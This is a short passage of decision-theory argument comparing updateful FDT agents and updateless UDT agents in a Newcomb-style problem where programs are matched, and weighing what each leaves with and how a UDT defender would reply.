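Unlike in the transparent-box case, an updateful FDT agent gives up the $1,000 here and an updateless agent takes it. Among players who have already seen a match, those who take one box leave with $1,000,000 and UDT agents leave with $1,000. A defender of UDT has to reply that one should count all the draws, although doing so gains the programmer only $1,000 divided by the number of programs in the set.
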